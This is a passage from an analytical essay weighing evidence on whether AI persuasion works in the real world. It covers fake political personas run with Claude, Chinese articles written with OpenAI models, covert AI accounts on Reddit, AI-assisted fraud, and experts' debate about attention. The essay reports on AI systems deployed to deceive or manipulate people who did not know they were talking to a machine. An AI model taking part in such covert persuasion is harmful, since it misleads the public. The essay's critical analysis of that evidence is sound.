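The scale is useful because investigators can usually trace where a post has spread but can't see what its readers came to believe. However, spread is closer to *r* than to *d* in the harm formula. A post can reach category 5 because a celebrity shared it to mock it. An operation that persuaded thousands of people one at a time in private messages would stay in the lowest categories, because nobody would have passed the messages on.

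In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas, including to decide when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their content went viral, but the operators seemed to want long-lasting relationships more than sudden popularity. Anthropic couldn't measure whether the interactions changed anyone's opinion.

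Other operations publish through outlets that already have an audience. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that a Chinese operation had used OpenAI's models to write long articles critical of the United States, which mainstream news outlets in Latin America published in Spanish. Publication put the articles in front of readers, but it doesn't show that the readers found them convincing.

The first report is also a very small sample, with only five operations. If one in five operations succeeded and OpenAI were equally likely to catch any of them, the chance that all five in a report were failures would still be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The report dates from May 2024, so it can't show what the much more persuasive models of 2026 would achieve.

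Successful operations may also be harder to catch. Suppose 10 out of 100 operations succeed, and investigators find half of the failures but only one in ten of the successes. They would find 45 failures and one success, which is a success rate of about 2% when the true rate is 10%. OpenAI also has a better view of people who use its own products than of people who run an open model on their own computers.

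However, this bias has limits, because an operation that reached millions of people would attract journalists, rival governments and investigators, making it easier to find. The operations that investigators miss are more likely to be small or slow than very large. Despite the bias, the known failures show that a persuader who can produce unlimited fluent text may still have no readers.

Tadepalli's evidence from everyday browsing is weaker. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that a remark from an unknown account ever changed anyone's mind about this. That may well be true of those accounts, but readers mostly notice the AI accounts that write badly or repeat each other. The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit persuaded people who didn't know they were arguing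 with AI, and anyone reading those replies would have counted them as human persuasion. The Nvidia accounts may also have had a different purpose, such as making officials think that a policy was popular.

### What fraud losses measure

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, a record and 25% more than in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an Associated Press and FRONTLINE investigation published by Fortune, cites these figures and attributes the growing losses to advances in AI and cryptocurrency. The total can't support the conclusion that AI persuasion works in the real world.

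Most victims never report fraud, so reported losses can rise without any increase in fraud. Reported losses rose 25% to $15.9 billion in 2025, which implies about $12.7 billion in 2024. The FTC estimates that real losses in 2024 were close to $200 billion, so reports covered roughly 6.4% of the money. If real losses had stayed at $200 billion in 2025, a rise in the reported share to 8% would explain the whole 25% increase.

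The victims' accounts show why so few report the crime. Those who expect ridicule and don't expect to get their money back have little reason to report it. One widower lost $800,000 to someone he had met online, and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. He said he had tried to report the crime to the local police and the FBI, but nothing came of it. Another scammer then contacted him and offered to help him recover the money for a further payment. The reporters interviewed 58 people who had lost between several thousand dollars and $4 million each. Only one had got any money back, in a settlement with her bank.

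Suppose, though, that the whole 25% rise was real. Better persuasion is only one of the things that could have caused it:

- Cheaper text and automation let a gang contact more people, which raises *N* in the harm formula.
- Translation adds victims who speak other languages, which also raises *N*.
- Voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's voice, can make someone answer a call or believe a false identity. This may raise *r* or *d*, but a text-based test of persuasion doesn't measure it.
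- Cryptocurrency makes payments harder to trace or recover, so a victim may lose more.
- A chatbot might simply be better at talking people into paying, which would raise *d*. This is the only change of the five that a persuasion test would detect.

If *N*, *r*, *d* and *L* each rose by just under 6% for everyone, total losses would rise by 25%. A rise in *N* alone could produce the same increase, with no improvement in persuasion. Total losses also depend on how many gangs are operating. Local authorities destroyed much of the Myanmar compound used to target the widower, but many operations moved and new sites opened immediately.

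Victims' reports are a limited guide to how many scams involve AI, because they depend on what the victims noticed. This affects both the FBI's count of complaints that involve AI and Gallup's survey estimate of the share of scams that do. Suppose that AI plays a part in 60% of scams, that a quarter of the victims of those scams realise it, and that one in ten victims of other scams wrongly blames AI. About 19% of all victims would then report an AI scam, less than a third of the true share. Reports could also overstate the share if news about AI made people suspect it in scams that didn't use it.

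Even a perfect count of cases involving AI would include some in which AI made no difference. For example, workers in the scam compounds use ChatGPT to polish their English, but a victim might have sent the money even if the English had been clumsier.

Researchers would need records from inside the operations to separate these causes. Leaked documents and cryptocurrency addresses let the reporters trace the widower's money to the compound and show him hundreds of pages of conversations he had thought were encrypted. With enough records like these, researchers could work out how many people a gang contacted, what share replied and what share paid, before and after the gang adopted AI. An increase in payments per reply would be much better evidence of improved persuasion than an increase in national losses, though researchers would still need to check that the gang had not become better at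 choosing victims.

### Is attention the obstacle?

Simon and Tadepalli both think that the difficulty of getting people's attention holds AI persuasion back. Tadepalli calls the laboratory "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their opinions very strongly and trust the AI by default. A real-world canvasser has to get someone's attention before being turned away. Simon adds that changing an established opinion is harder still.

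This explains the low reply rates well, but a fraudster can profit from a reply rate that would be useless to a campaign. Many people also bring questions to chatbots on their own, so no campaign has to find them. Simon and Tadepalli could reply that attention alone is not enough, since eight weeks of covert remarks had very little effect on people who were already using a chatbot. But that experiment tested passing remarks, not slanted answers to users' questions.

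Linch distinguishes four levels of persuasive ability: the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best humans, and superhuman persuasion. In Linch's view, current AI probably falls between the first two. AI has beaten champion debaters, but Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships, persuading whole populations and inventing ideologies as well as winning an argument. An AI could beat every debater by text and still be mediocre at most of these.

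Linch gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments. The obvious objection is that this impression comes from the kind of evidence examined above, which could easily miss moderate effects. Human professionals ran the campaigns in earlier field experiments, which found that campaign contact had an average effect of about zero on which candidate people chose in general elections. The lack of a visible effect on an election therefore doesn't show that AI is less persuasive than the median professional. Linch's best answer is that professionals also sell products, negotiate agreements and write popular books, where their success is much easier to see, and that AI should have to match that record before anyone calls it their equal.

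Linch also thinks tests may underestimate what the models could do, because researchers can't let a model lie freely or spend months building a relationship, and academic studies lag behind the newest models. The main example, GPT-4o's much higher percentile on Reddit than in OpenAI's own test, is weak because the two percentiles measure different things. The *Science* experiments provide better support, since choosing replies with a reward model made open models noticeably more persuasive. Even so, Tadepalli could reply that a more persuasive message has no effect if nobody reads it.

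Simon and Linch disagree partly about what the word "persuasive" covers. Linch counts getting attention as part of persuasiveness, while Simon treats it as a separate obstacle. Both can agree that AI argues very well and reaches few people, but their views suggest different outcomes as models improve. If getting attention is a skill, better models may learn it, as Meta's chatbots became more engaging through repeated training. But if the limit is how much time people have and how many strangers they are willing to listen to, better models will mostly compete with each other for the same attention.

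Models have improved fastest at tasks with answers that a computer can check, and Tadepalli also wants to use persuasion to find out how far this progress extends to tasks that are hard to grade, such as deciding what research to pursue. Tadepalli considers persuasion a rare hard-to-grade skill for which we can compare test results with the real world. But the comparison is limited because most measurements of real-world persuasion are much cruder than the tests. The eight-week chatbot experiment is a better basis for Tadepalli's case than the midterms, because it had a control group and could detect an effect of less than a tenth of a standard deviation.
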